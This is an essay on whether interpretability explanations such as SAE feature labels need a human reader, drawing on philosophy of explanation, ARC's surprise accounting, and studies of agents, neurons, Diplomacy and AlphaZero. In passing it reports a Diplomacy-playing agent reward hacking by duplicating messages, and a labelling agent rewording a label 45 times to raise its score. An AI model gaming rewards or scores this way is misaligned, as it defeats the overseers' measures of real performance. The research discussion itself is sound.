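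Hempel wanted a concept of explanation that doesn't depend on the listener, and took mathematical proof as the model. A beginner may find a sound proof unintelligible, or be satisfied by an argument that no mathematician would accept, but neither reaction affects whether the argument is a proof. *Hempel on scientific understanding* (Hu, 2021) lists Hempel's conditions for a good scientific explanation, none of which refers to a reader: the explanation must be a valid or inductively strong argument, contain a general law, have testable content, and be true.

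*Deductive-Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation* (Hempel, 1962) also gives explanation and prediction the same structure. A feature's label fits that structure fairly well. The law is "this feature fires on dates in legal contracts", the circumstance is that a lease contains "3 March 2019", and the conclusion is that the feature fires there. This inference is a prediction if a scorer makes it before seeing the activations, and an explanation if someone makes it afterwards.

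Hempel only partly supports this case, because he also wrote that scientific explanation "seeks to provide a systematic understanding of empirical phenomena". Some philosophers think he contradicted himself. Hu tries to resolve the conflict by proposing that a good explanation is one that would give understanding to ideal scientists, but admits that Hempel never said this. These scientists start out puzzled, but they can tell whether each statement is true, see whether the conclusion follows, and apply the theory in new contexts. A language model that applies a label correctly to new passages has at least some of the third ability. But Hu treats understanding as a psychological state, a kind of insight, and a critic could reasonably doubt that the model has any.

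Correct prediction alone doesn't show what causes an outcome. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but pushing the needle down doesn't bring rain. The philosopher James Woodward therefore holds that explaining an outcome means knowing how it would have differed if an intervention, which need not be a human action, had changed its causes. Building on this account, Hitchcock and Woodward argue that one explanation is deeper than another if the relationship it describes holds under a wider range of interventions, and so answers more questions about what would happen if things were different.

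*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* includes this requirement in its definition of the field, which covers only causal and falsifiable explanations. It contrasts these with statistical explanations, in which X explains Y if learning X changes the probability of Y. A detection score is statistical evidence in this sense, because it shows that learning whether a passage contains a contract date changes the probability that the feature fires. To meet Woodward's standard, researchers also have to change the feature and check whether the model loses track of, say, when a notice period ends.

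These standards are demanding even without a human reader. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) ask that claims about a network's internals be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and they regard prediction as the strongest test. Their example is a translation model's neuron that makes the Spanish word for "the" masculine. If every doctor in the training text is a man and every man is a doctor, the labels "fires on doctors" and "fires on men" predict the neuron's activity equally well on that text. Only the first label would reveal a bias in the model, and researchers need cases outside the training text to tell which label is correct. Lee and colleagues rate four common families of methods and find that none meets all three standards. SAEs get a "maybe" for falsifiability and prediction and fail on reproducibility, partly because an SAE's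 features depend on its training text.

### Counting surprise

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of making AI systems do what people intend, has developed a numerical measure of how much an explanation explains. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, which Jacob Hilton published in 2024, begins with ARC's hope of verifying that a network won't behave dangerously in unforeseen situations. A proof would be ideal, but ARC considers proofs unworkable for large networks because they have to allow for the worst possible interaction between every pair of parts, even when that interaction is irrelevant to the behaviour being verified.

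ARC's alternative is a heuristic explanation, in which we assume that a system has no structure except what someone has pointed out, and make a best guess on that basis. For example, our best guess is that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, because we have no reason to expect any digit to be more common than another. Nobody has proved this, and if someone found a pattern in the digits, we would revise the guess.

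To compare heuristic explanations, ARC counts surprise in bits, where one bit is the surprise of a fair coin landing heads:

$$\text{total surprise} = \text{surprise of the explanation} + \text{surprise given the explanation}$$

The first term counts everything in the explanation that could have been different, and the second measures how much the explanation leaves unpredicted. A lower total means a better explanation.

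Hilton's worked example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true-or-false inputs. The same inputs feed a top half and a bottom half, and a final OR gate combines the two. The circuit looks random, yet it outputs TRUE for all 256 input combinations. With no explanation, each output is as surprising as a coin toss, so the total surprise is 256 bits.

An explanation could start with the last gate, which is an OR. Stating this takes one bit, because the gate might have been an AND. An OR gate gives TRUE on three quarters of random inputs, so each TRUE now carries only $\log_2(1/0.75) \approx 0.415$ bits of surprise. Next, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a matching pattern, which takes 15 bits to state and raises the chance of TRUE to about 78%. Finally, wherever the top half has an AND, the bottom half has an OR, and vice versa. Stating this takes another seven bits and completes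 the explanation. The bottom half is the negation of the top half, so one of them is always TRUE, and the final OR therefore always gives TRUE.

| Explanation | Its own surprise | Surprise left over | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of ANDs and ORs | 23 | 0 | 23 |

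The pattern of NOT gates is a true observation, but on its own it costs almost exactly as much as it saves.

The same sum can show what is wrong with some feature labels. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the contract-date feature fires in 100 passages out of a million. For someone who knows only how often it fires, the full record of where it fires holds about 1,473 bits of surprise. If each word of a label is a choice from 10,000 words, the generic label "dates" takes about 13 bits, and if 20,000 of the million passages contain dates, it leaves about 908 bits unexplained. "Dates in legal contracts" takes 53 bits and, if it is always right, leaves nothing unexplained. An overfitted label that listed the 100 passages would also leave nothing unexplained, but it would take 1,468 bits, so it would be hardly better than no explanation.

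The bit counts depend on some arbitrary choices, though. Identifying the OR gate takes one bit if gates can only be ANDs or ORs, but two if there are four equally likely types. With natural-language labels, someone or something also has to decide whether a passage fits a label such as "a date in a legal contract", and the total doesn't include that reader's background knowledge or mistakes. ARC avoids this problem by working with mathematical explanations instead.

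### Explanations that only an algorithm reads

ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) explicitly drops the requirement that people understand an explanation. ARC expects the structure of neural networks to be far too complex for people to understand in full. It imagines explanations in a formal language, perhaps as long as the network itself and just as incomprehensible to a person. An algorithm would use the explanation to estimate how the network behaves.

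The advantage should be greatest for rare events. Suppose a network does something catastrophic only when three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Estimating the risk by running the network on random inputs would take about $10^{18}$ tries. An algorithm given the three conditions could estimate the probability of each separately, using about three million tries in total, and multiply the results.

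ARC's goal is an estimator that is at least as accurate as random sampling for the same amount of computation. The first version of this goal had a loophole, because the explanation could simply contain the right answer for the estimator to copy out. ARC closed it by requiring good answers to a whole family of questions, with the question $c$ chosen at random:

$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\big(G(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon)-\mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big)^2\Big] \le \varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big]$$

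Here $M_\theta$ is the network with parameters $\theta$, $\pi$ is the explanation, $G$ is the estimator and $x$ is a random input. The right-hand side is the error expected from averaging $1/\varepsilon^2$ random runs. Held-out examples serve a similar purpose for feature labels, because an explanation that only stores old answers won't help with new examples.

ARC also requires the estimate to be mechanistic, which it defines only informally as deduced from the network's structure instead of generalised from examples. Suppose that a rough argument puts a network's average output at 0, but the network outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tested. A sampling method would estimate the average as 1. ARC's estimator should give $100/2^n$, where $2^n$ is the number of possible inputs, because nothing deduced so far implies that the other inputs also produce 1.

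By this standard, detection, fuzzing and simulation are all sampling methods. ARC therefore supports only part of the case for machine grading. It agrees that nobody needs to understand an explanation, but it wouldn't count good scores on sampled examples as a mechanistic explanation.

ARC has so far found its own standard very hard to meet. Its *AlgZoo* is a collection of tiny networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks such as finding the second-largest number in a list. ARC's explanation of a ten-parameter network has about 40 bits of surprise, and ARC thinks it more or less understands a network with 32 parameters. It has not managed to explain one with 432 parameters, which is right 95.3% of the time on lists of ten numbers. ARC's staff describe their approach as ambitious and mechanistic but doubt that "interpretability" is the right word for it.

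Researchers have made more progress on untrained networks. In May 2026, ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reported an algorithm that estimates the average output of a randomly initialised network from its weights, without running it. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the computation. The method relies on the weights being random, so ARC still has to extend it to trained networks.

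Paul Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, describes two bets in *Returning to ARC*. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the phenomenon, which he gives less than even odds. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete.

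### Human agreement as a standard

The case for replacing human judgement as the standard for explanations is stronger if that judgement is unreliable. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) found several problems with it in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*. They built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 that designs its own experiments to work out what individual parts of a network do. They gave it six sets of components, mostly attention heads, that people had already analysed, and had GPT-5 compare its explanations with the published ones.

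The agent's answers often differed from the published ones, but the agent wasn't always wrong when they did. Researchers had described one head in Pythia-160M, a small language model, as a "previous-token head", one that attends to the token just before the current one. Haklay and colleagues checked 150 passages from the Pile, a large text collection, and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. That is far more often than we'd expect from a head with no preference, so the label has some basis, but it is wrong more often than it is right.

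Agreement with people can also be misleading. One of the six tasks involves sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the model should continue with "Mary". Claude could recite the published analysis of this task from memory, including which heads do what. An agent that agrees with the experts may therefore be repeating their published analysis. Memory can't explain all of the agent's performance, since the agent did much worse when the researchers heavily scrambled its experimental results.

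Haklay and colleagues propose a test that doesn't use human explanations. If two heads do the same job, then giving one head the other's weights should barely change the model's output. For each pair of heads, they swap the weights that determine where a head looks (KQ) and, separately, the weights that determine what it passes on (OV). They then measure how far the model's next-token predictions move:

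$$\mathrm{dist}(h_1,h_2)=\tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\sqrt{\mathrm{JSD}_{KQ}(h_1,h_2)}+\sqrt{\mathrm{JSD}_{OV}(h_1,h_2)}\Big)$$

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which OpenAI also used for ablation scoring. The agent groups heads by their presumed shared function, and each grouping gets a silhouette score. The score is close to 1 if heads are much closer to their own group than to any other, and negative if they tend to be closer to another group.

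On this test, the experts' groupings scored between 0.02 and 0.21 across five tasks, beating the agent's average on every task. The agent's averages ranged from −0.13 to 0.07, and random groupings scored −0.18 or worse. The agent's best run beat the experts on three tasks, but that comparison favors the agent because it had up to fifteen attempts. The 42% head shows that a published label can be wrong, but the swap test gives no reason to prefer the machine's analysis in general.

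The test also scores only the groups. An agent could group the right heads together, wrongly describe them all as counting commas, and get the same score as an agent with the right description. Features have labels but usually no groups, so they still need a test of the labels themselves.

A 2026 comparison by Parkhamchuk and Payne appears to show that machines write much better labels than experts do. They report 58% for human experts, 82% for an agent that could run experiments and 84% for Delphi, EleutherAI's standard pipeline. But the 58% is the experts' detection score, while the other two figures are averages over three schemes. The full results, for 27 features of Gemma 2 2b, are less lopsided:

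| Labels from | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% |

The experts' labels still score clearly worse on detection and fuzzing. This is surprising, because human labels matched machine ones on both schemes in the larger comparison by Paulo and colleagues. A likely reason is that the experts were trying to cover weak activations and edge cases and to describe effects on the output, rather than writing for the scorer. Parkhamchuk and Payne consider the experts' labels the better explanations.

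Delphi's label for one feature was just "The phrase 'so far'", and it scored 97.5% on detection. The expert's label, which said the feature fires on "so" or "thus" in "so far" and "thus far", and on "to" in "to date", scored 59%. Another expert label scored about 30%, well below chance, although it had held up when people tested it by hand.

The experts may have been wrong about what predicts a feature, or the scorer, Claude Haiku 4.5, may have been bad at applying labels with qualifications. If the scorer was the problem, the scores partly measure how easy a label is for Haiku to use. The agent's behaviour gives some support to this second explanation. It once made 45 attempts at rewording a label for a gain of two percentage points, without investigating the feature further. It also rarely used its steering tool, because what it learned from steering didn't raise its score. Parkhamchuk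 and Payne draw a third conclusion, which they call weakly supported, that many SAE features may have no clean one-sentence description, so no method can score much higher.

Someone who thinks prediction is enough can accept all of this. If a scorer uses a correct label poorly, the fault is in the scorer, and a better scorer might fix it. But anyone who argues this can't treat the current scores as conclusive evidence of which labels are correct.

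### Goodfire's neuron descriptions

The best recent evidence for the view comes from the interpretability company Goodfire. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, November 2026) returns to ordinary neurons, which the field had largely abandoned in favour of SAE features. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a much larger model than the ones in most labelling studies. Setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero on each run raised the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, by only 2.9%. A description that covers only a neuron's strong activations might therefore cover most of what the neuron does.

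AI agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote the descriptions. Goodfire then tested the descriptions in three ways. In one test, a judge model used them to predict whether a neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text, which is an easy comparison. In another, a model read the description and wrote text to activate the neuron. This text made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

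The third test is the most impressive. Goodfire ablated a neuron, which damages the network's predictions, and then replaced the missing activations with ones a model had simulated from the description. This repaired 73% of the recoverable damage. For example, if ablation raised the loss by 0.010 and at most 0.008 of that was recoverable, the simulated activations would recover a little under 0.006. Like OpenAI's ablation scoring, this tests more than correlation, because the network runs on the predicted values.

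The three results provide much of the evidence this view needs, since the descriptions predict activity, stand in for it during a run and enable a model to produce it. The evidence is still incomplete. The 73% applies only to strong activations, roughly the top and bottom 3% of a neuron's range. If a text written from a description sets an activation record, the description names something that drives the neuron, but it could still be too narrow. Tigges and colleagues also accept that some neurons have several unrelated roles.

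They also argue that inputs which seem unrelated to a person can turn out to share a regularity once one knows what the neuron computes. They therefore sort a neuron's activations by the computations they take part in, and treat similarity of meaning as secondary. If they are right, a person's impression that a neuron responds to unrelated inputs is weak evidence that it does.

### The comparison with machine-checked proof

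Mathematicians already accept results that nobody has read in full. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers (*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, in the newsletter Understanding AI, November 2026). He found the proof with the company's model, Claude. It is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A person reading one line per second would need about 197 days without sleep to finish it. The Lean community certified the proof as correct on November 21, after several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Lean and Mathlib communities, November 2026).

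If a proof can establish a theorem before anyone understands it, perhaps a label can also be a valid explanation before anyone understands it. Hempel's comparison of explanation with proof supports this up to a point. He used it to argue that the standard for a good explanation needn't refer to a reader, but he did not claim that scientific explanations are as certain as proofs. The Lean proof illustrates such a standard.

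Feature labels aren't checked as thoroughly as a Lean proof. Lean's core is a small program that applies fixed rules to all 17 million lines, so a single invalid step would make the proof fail. A scorer tests a label on only a sample of passages. If the label predicts 100 out of 100 randomly chosen passages correctly, its true error rate could still be almost 3%, at 95% confidence, which would mean nearly 30,000 mistakes over a million passages. This limit holds only if the label is later used on the same kind of text.

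The checkers also differ. Lean gives the same result on the same proof every time, and people can inspect the rules it follows. A scorer is another neural network, which raises the question of who checks it, and its score may change when someone rewords a label without changing its meaning. A Lean theorem also has an exact statement, so mathematicians can read it and confirm that it is the Riemann hypothesis. The label "Dates in legal contracts" is less precise, because it leaves open whether an unsigned draft counts as a contract or "the first Monday after signing" counts as a date.

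None of this refutes the view, because most of science also rests on samples. Physicists trust laws without proof after testing them on a tiny share of the cases they cover. A label that has passed varied and difficult tests, including interventions, could earn the same kind of trust. Rare behaviour is harder to test, because a label that fails on one passage in a million will pass a random test of 100 passages 99.99% of the time. The situations that worry ARC most may be at least that rare.

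## The case that someone has to understand the explanation

Critics of machine grading think a feature label that nobody understands lacks something important even if every prediction based on it comes true, though they disagree about what it lacks. Such a label differs from a proof that mathematicians accept without reading, because the mathematicians still know what the proof proves.

### The flagpole and its shadow

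The oldest complaint is that predicting something isn't the same as explaining it. The usual example, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, is a flagpole. Given the pole's height $h$ and the angle $\theta$ of the sun above the horizon, we can work out the length $s$ of the shadow:

$$s = \frac{h}{\tan\theta}$$

With the sun at 45 degrees, a 10-metre pole casts a 10-metre shadow, and the pole's height explains the shadow's length. Someone who measures the shadow can work backwards to the correct height of the pole, but the shadow doesn't explain why the pole is that tall. Hempel's account gives explanation and prediction the same structure, so it doesn't distinguish between the two directions.

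The philosopher Wesley Salmon argued that irrelevancies are "harmless in arguments but fatal in explanations". In his example, no man who takes birth control pills gets pregnant, and John Jones is a man who takes them, so John Jones doesn't get pregnant. The argument is sound, but the pills don't explain why he doesn't get pregnant.

A feature label can score well in a test and still name the wrong cause or include an irrelevant detail. Suppose a feature responds to dates in legal contracts. If every contract in the test puts its date straight after the words "made on", the label "whatever follows 'made on'" predicts the feature perfectly, although the phrase may have no influence on it. If all the contracts are in English, the label "dates in English-language legal contracts" scores as well as "dates in legal contracts", even if the language has no effect on the feature.

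Interventions solve most of this problem. Sawing the pole in half shortens its shadow, but shining a lamp on the shadow doesn't change the pole. Researchers can likewise replace the date with a tenant's name, or translate the lease into French, and see whether the feature still fires. Anyone who accepts Woodward's view that explaining something means knowing what interventions would change should be fairly satisfied with this.

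A label may correctly describe what makes a feature fire, and a second text may describe what the feature does to the output, without either explaining how the network gets from one to the other. Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi would count that as a gap. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, they require a mechanistic explanation to be about the network itself rather than the software around it, to refer to things that exist in the network, to trace the causes step by step, and to be falsifiable.

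They also distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. It is explanatorily faithful if the intermediate values it gives for each layer also closely match the network's activations there. For example, two programs might sort a list correctly, one by swapping neighbours and the other by splitting the list and merging the pieces. A description of the first program would correctly predict the second's outputs but be wrong about how the second works.

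By this standard, a feature label is at most one line of an explanation. But the standard doesn't require a human reader, and a computer could compare values layer by layer much more easily than a person. The flagpole example is a good reason to demand more than a detection score, but it doesn't show that a person has to understand the result.

### An explanation for someone

A more direct argument is that an explanation needs someone to understand it. *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding* (De Regt and Dieks, 2003) treats understanding nature as one of the aims of science and ties it to whether a theory is intelligible. Which theories are intelligible depends on the context and can change over time. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of de Regt's later book, *Understanding Scientific Understanding*, the test is whether scientists can recognise a theory's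 characteristic consequences in qualitative terms, without exact calculation. For example, someone who thinks of a gas as moving molecules can see that heating a sealed container will raise the pressure, before working out by how much.

A lawyer who reads the label "dates in legal contracts" can tell at once that the feature should not activate on a birthday card. If the label were an odd string of words that only a scorer could use, the lawyer would have to run the scorer for each new text.

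People may not be the only ones who can pass such a test, though. De Regt (2015), in *Scientific understanding*, describes understanding as the ability to use a theory to predict how a system will behave, and a scorer has some of that ability. De Regt also argues that the crucial condition for understanding is intelligibility rather than truth, so scientists can gain understanding from idealised or even fictional models. That may be right about science, but it makes understanding a poor way to validate a label, since a false label can be intelligible.

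People treat the feeling of understanding as a sign that an explanation is correct. In the 2002 paper "Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding", the philosopher J. D. Trout argued that this feeling comes partly from overconfidence and hindsight bias, the tendency to think, once we know an outcome, that we saw it coming. Feature labels seem likely to trigger hindsight bias because readers often see a label beside the passages that activate the feature most strongly, where the pattern looks obvious.

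Trout warns about the feeling of understanding, whereas de Regt and Dieks treat understanding as a skill. The best way to test the argument for a human audience is therefore to give people an explanation and see what they can do with it. Barez and colleagues propose measuring how much better people predict with the explanation than other people do without it, but few researchers have measured anything like this.

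### Whether explanations help people

In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) report what they believe is the first human study of whether SAE features are useful for a practical task. They trained the language model Qwen3-235B to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate, make alliances and betray each other. They then fed transcripts of its games to another model, Gemma 3, and used an SAE to find features that became more or less common as Qwen's training progressed.

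A language model labelled these features and grouped related ones into "meta-features", such as adopting the persona of Napoleon. Separately, language models summarised the games and directly proposed ways in which behaviour had changed. Both methods produced hypotheses that some behaviour increases or decreases over training.

Three developers of the Diplomacy environment rated 54 hypotheses without knowing where each came from. They judged whether each was worth exploring and whether they could apply it unambiguously to new examples. In a second study, 32 volunteers saw pairs of short excerpts, one from early in training and one from late, and tried to pick the later one. They answered five pairs without help and then the same five with a hypothesis. The last column below gives the average of the accuracies Yan and colleagues report for individual hypotheses.

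| Source of hypothesis | Rated worth exploring | Rated easy to apply | Volunteers' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries by language models | 90% | 86% | 32% |
| SAE meta-features | 85% | 83% | 57% |
| Single SAE features | 63% | 72% | not tested |
| No hypothesis | – | – | 48% |

The hypotheses that experts liked best, those from summaries, helped volunteers least. Only one of these six raised accuracy above the 48% that volunteers achieved with no hypothesis, compared with seven of the 12 from meta-features. Volunteers reached 100% accuracy with the best hypothesis, which was about players dividing the map into spheres of influence. With a hypothesis that the agent grew more willing to take risks, their accuracy was 22%, far below the 50% expected by chance. Average accuracy across all 18 hypotheses was also about 48%.

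This is roughly what Trout would have predicted, but the comparison isn't entirely fair because the raters were experts and the volunteers weren't. Yan and colleagues also point out that the summaries describe long-term strategy, which is hard to see in an excerpt of 250 tokens.

The design has more serious problems. The unaided round always came first, so some of the gains may come from a second look at the same pair. Every gain is also measured against the pooled 48%, not against the unaided accuracy on that hypothesis's own pairs, so the gain is inflated for any hypothesis that happened to get easy pairs. If the 277 responses divide evenly, each hypothesis has about eight answers in each round, which is too few to trust the ranking. The researchers chose excerpts in which the relevant feature was active, so the task mostly tested whether people could spot a behaviour they had just read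 about, and many couldn't. For the hypothesis about foreign-language diplomacy, several pairs didn't contain the behaviour.

The hypotheses helped language models more than they helped the volunteers. On a similar task, 26 of 29 meta-feature hypotheses significantly helped language models acting as judges. Yan and colleagues also added ten of the hypotheses to the instructions of an untrained Qwen3 model, and its average game score rose from 38.2 to 43.7. They report a p-value of 0.006, but that matches twenty games per group. They describe ten per group, which gives a p-value a little over 0.05 with the same averages and spreads. The ten hypotheses included "reciprocal exchange", with which the volunteers had scored 46%.

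### Who checks the checker

If people can't use a label themselves, they have to rely on the model that can. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare a model that gives answers without reasons to an oracle, which we can believe only for outside reasons, such as its track record. They want researchers to believe a claim because of the content of an explanation. A scorer that gives a high score to a label people can't read is such an oracle. If a second model checks the scorer, researchers need outside reasons to believe the second model too.

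The regress stops if a person can understand the test, even without understanding the label. If a stranger hands you a list of racing tips in a language you can't read, and a translator uses it to pick 50 winners in a row, you can check the picks against the race results without reading the list or trusting the translator. You could also hand the translator a fake list, to check whether the picks depend on the tips or just on the translator's knowledge of horses. Researchers can test a scorer the same way, by comparing its predictions under the real label with its predictions under another feature's label.

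The Diplomacy study used three machine judges from different model families. Without a hypothesis, their agreement was 0.04 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With one, it rose to 0.61, and when all three agreed they were right 97% of the time. That accuracy is more convincing than the agreement alone, since models can share a mistake. It is measured against the training log's record of which excerpt came later, which doesn't depend on any model's judgment.

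Some tests have no such record. FADE's faithfulness score, for example, depends on a language model's judgement of whether steered text expresses the labelled concept. The regress is a real problem here, because someone has to check at least a sample of those judgements and can't do so without understanding the label.

A person who understands the label "dates in legal contracts" can also think of borderline cases outside the test, such as unsigned drafts. A model could generate such cases too, but a person who couldn't understand the label wouldn't know whether the model had included the important cases or only the easy ones.

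### Deciding what matters

Even if a scorer is perfectly reliable, someone has to decide which predictions are important. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that the best explanation depends partly on what someone wants to do with it, since crude steering needs less precision than a safety guarantee. They quote a maxim that we can only interpret a network at a given scale of precision, and add that someone must also choose how to measure precision. Balanced accuracy, for example, gives every activating passage the same weight, even if only one matters to anybody.

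The translation neuron described by Lee and colleagues, which might fire on doctors or on men, shows why this choice needs outside knowledge. They note that regulations may forbid some decisions from using protected characteristics, even when each output looks fine. The difference between "doctors" and "men" matters more than the difference between "doctors" and "surgeons" because of people's views about discrimination, not because of anything in the neuron's activations.

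Something similar happened in the Diplomacy experiment. The agent received 0.02 points for each message it sent during movement phases, and it learned to send duplicates. It also started writing duplicate diary entries, which earned no points. The label "duplicate diary entries" would score equally well whether the habit was harmless or worrying. Yan and colleagues knew the reward rule, so they recognised the habit as reward hacking, meaning that the agent was exploiting the rule instead of playing well, and saw that it had spread to an unrewarded action.

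Someone who thinks prediction is enough could answer that people only need to supply the values, not understand each explanation. A company could list the outcomes it wants to avoid, and a machine could amplify each feature in turn and report which ones make those outcomes more likely. If amplifying a feature makes a model give instructions for building a weapon, the feature is dangerous whatever it represents. This is a strong answer for dangers on the list, but it may miss surprises such as duplicate diary entries, which the researchers found while investigating by hand.

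Their comparison of two training runs, one of which stalled, suggests that people can detect a failing run without understanding the features, but need to understand them to repair it. A simple classifier using 20 SAE features began to tell the runs apart at batch 6, while the rewards diverged only at batch 9. When the researchers inspected the feature responsible, they found that it tracked correct use of the tool that ends a phase of the game, which the failing run had never learned.

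### Explanatory optimism

All this assumes that people could understand the explanations if they tried. Ayonrinde and Jaburi broaden the conjecture that few or no alien concepts are vital to a network into the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. The strong form of the principle is that people can understand everything important to a network's behaviour, and the weak form is that they can understand most of it.

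The principle allows people help such as enough time, memory aids and concise explanations. It also applies only to intelligences within some "explanatory complexity class", an idea modeled on the theory of computation, in which any general-purpose computer can simulate any other. Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't argue that the principle is true, and they leave the definition of the class to later work. So for now the principle is more a statement of what the field needs than a testable claim.

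The analogy with computers is also less reassuring than it looks, because a person with enough paper and time could check every line of a hypothetical 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis and still not understand why it works. And even if the weak form of the claim is true, its exceptions could include the most dangerous behaviour.

If the principle is true, requiring human understanding slows validation without excluding any important explanation, but if it is false, the requirement would make researchers reject some correct explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also worry about dropping the requirement. As machines take over more intellectual work, people could end up living in a world built on knowledge that no human has.

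### Teaching people the concept

One compromise is to let machines find and test a new concept, and then teach it to people. The best attempt so far comes from chess, where programs have been stronger than the best humans for decades. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned the game only by playing against itself. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath and colleagues, 2022) still found many familiar human concepts in its network. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) looked for concepts that were new to people.

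They represented a concept as a direction in the network's activations, much like an SAE feature. AlphaZero chooses a move by searching through possible continuations, so for any position there is a line of play it prefers and others it considers worse. The researchers looked for a vector $v$ that gives the preferred line at least as high a value at every step:

$$\min \|v\|_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v^\top z_t^{+} \ge v^\top z_t^{-} \quad \text{for all } t$$

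Here $z_t^{+}$ and $z_t^{-}$ are the activations at step $t$ of the preferred line and the worse one. Minimising $\|v\|_1$, the sum of the absolute values of the vector's entries, pushes most of them to zero. To find ideas AlphaZero learned late, they used positions where two versions of it, rated 75 points apart, chose different moves.

Most of the resulting vectors were either familiar or useless, so the researchers filtered them twice. The first filter tested whether another network could learn the concept. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the teacher in less than 20% of the concept's positions. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. Students trained this way improved much more than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.

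The second filter was for novelty. The researchers tried to rebuild each vector from patterns in AlphaZero's games and, separately, from patterns in human games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games always gave the better match, which removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Fewer than 20 of every 1,000 candidates would survive both filters.

Schut and colleagues then recruited four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each worked on three or four concepts in three phases, with four puzzles per concept in each phase. They first solved puzzles unaided, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. They never saw a label or description of any concept. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

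| Grandmaster | Before | After | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 9 |

Their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. In one puzzle, a grandmaster wanted to put a bishop on a natural central square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened the black king, then retreated it to the same square. Because of that weakness, White could later give up the queen for two lesser pieces and stand better, a sacrifice that would otherwise lose. On the concept behind this puzzle, the grandmaster's score rose from none of four to two of four.

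The gains are encouraging but less certain than Schut and colleagues suggest. Results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two, for an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. They report a standard error of 0.12, but those counts imply at least 0.3. They call the study a proof of concept, and acknowledge that the puzzles may have varied in difficulty and that the training may have primed the players to look for strange moves in general. A control group that studied random AlphaZero games would have helped to rule out priming, but the study included a control of that kind only for the student networks, not for the grandmasters.

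If the gains are real, the players learned to use concepts that nobody had put into words. That counts as understanding here, because they applied what they had learned to new cases without a machine's help. Schut and colleagues wrote descriptions afterwards, but warned that these might not capture the concepts fully. Teaching people this way also takes a lot of work. A small SAE dictionary with 16,384 features would need about 1,260 studies of this size, and the grandmasters saw only concepts that another network had already learned.

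## Whether a high score depends on what the explanation says

A label's score often depends only partly on its content. A vague label can score higher than an accurate one, and on some test sets a program that isn't given the label outscores the language models that are. People tend to assume that the content determines the score, whether or not they think an explanation needs a human reader.

### Generic labels and hard negatives

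Suppose an explainer labels the contract-date feature "legal contracts". The label is generic because it fits features for signatures, rents and party names equally well, and it leaves out dates, the one thing this feature responds to. Yet it could easily score higher than "dates in legal contracts" on a detection test with 50 activating passages and 50 random ones. Every activating passage comes from a contract and hardly any random passage does, so a scorer using the generic label might get 49 right in each group. With the more specific label, the scorer also has to spot the date, and it might miss five dates in unusual formats.

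The order reverses if the test uses hard negatives, which are passages that resemble the activating ones but don't activate the feature. Here they could be 50 contract clauses without a date, such as clauses about liability or repairs.

| Label | Activating passages accepted | Random passages rejected | Score | Dateless contracts rejected | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "legal contracts" | 49 of 50 | 49 of 50 | 0.98 | 2 of 50 | 0.51 |
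| "dates in legal contracts" | 45 of 50 | 49 of 50 | 0.94 | 44 of 50 | 0.89 |

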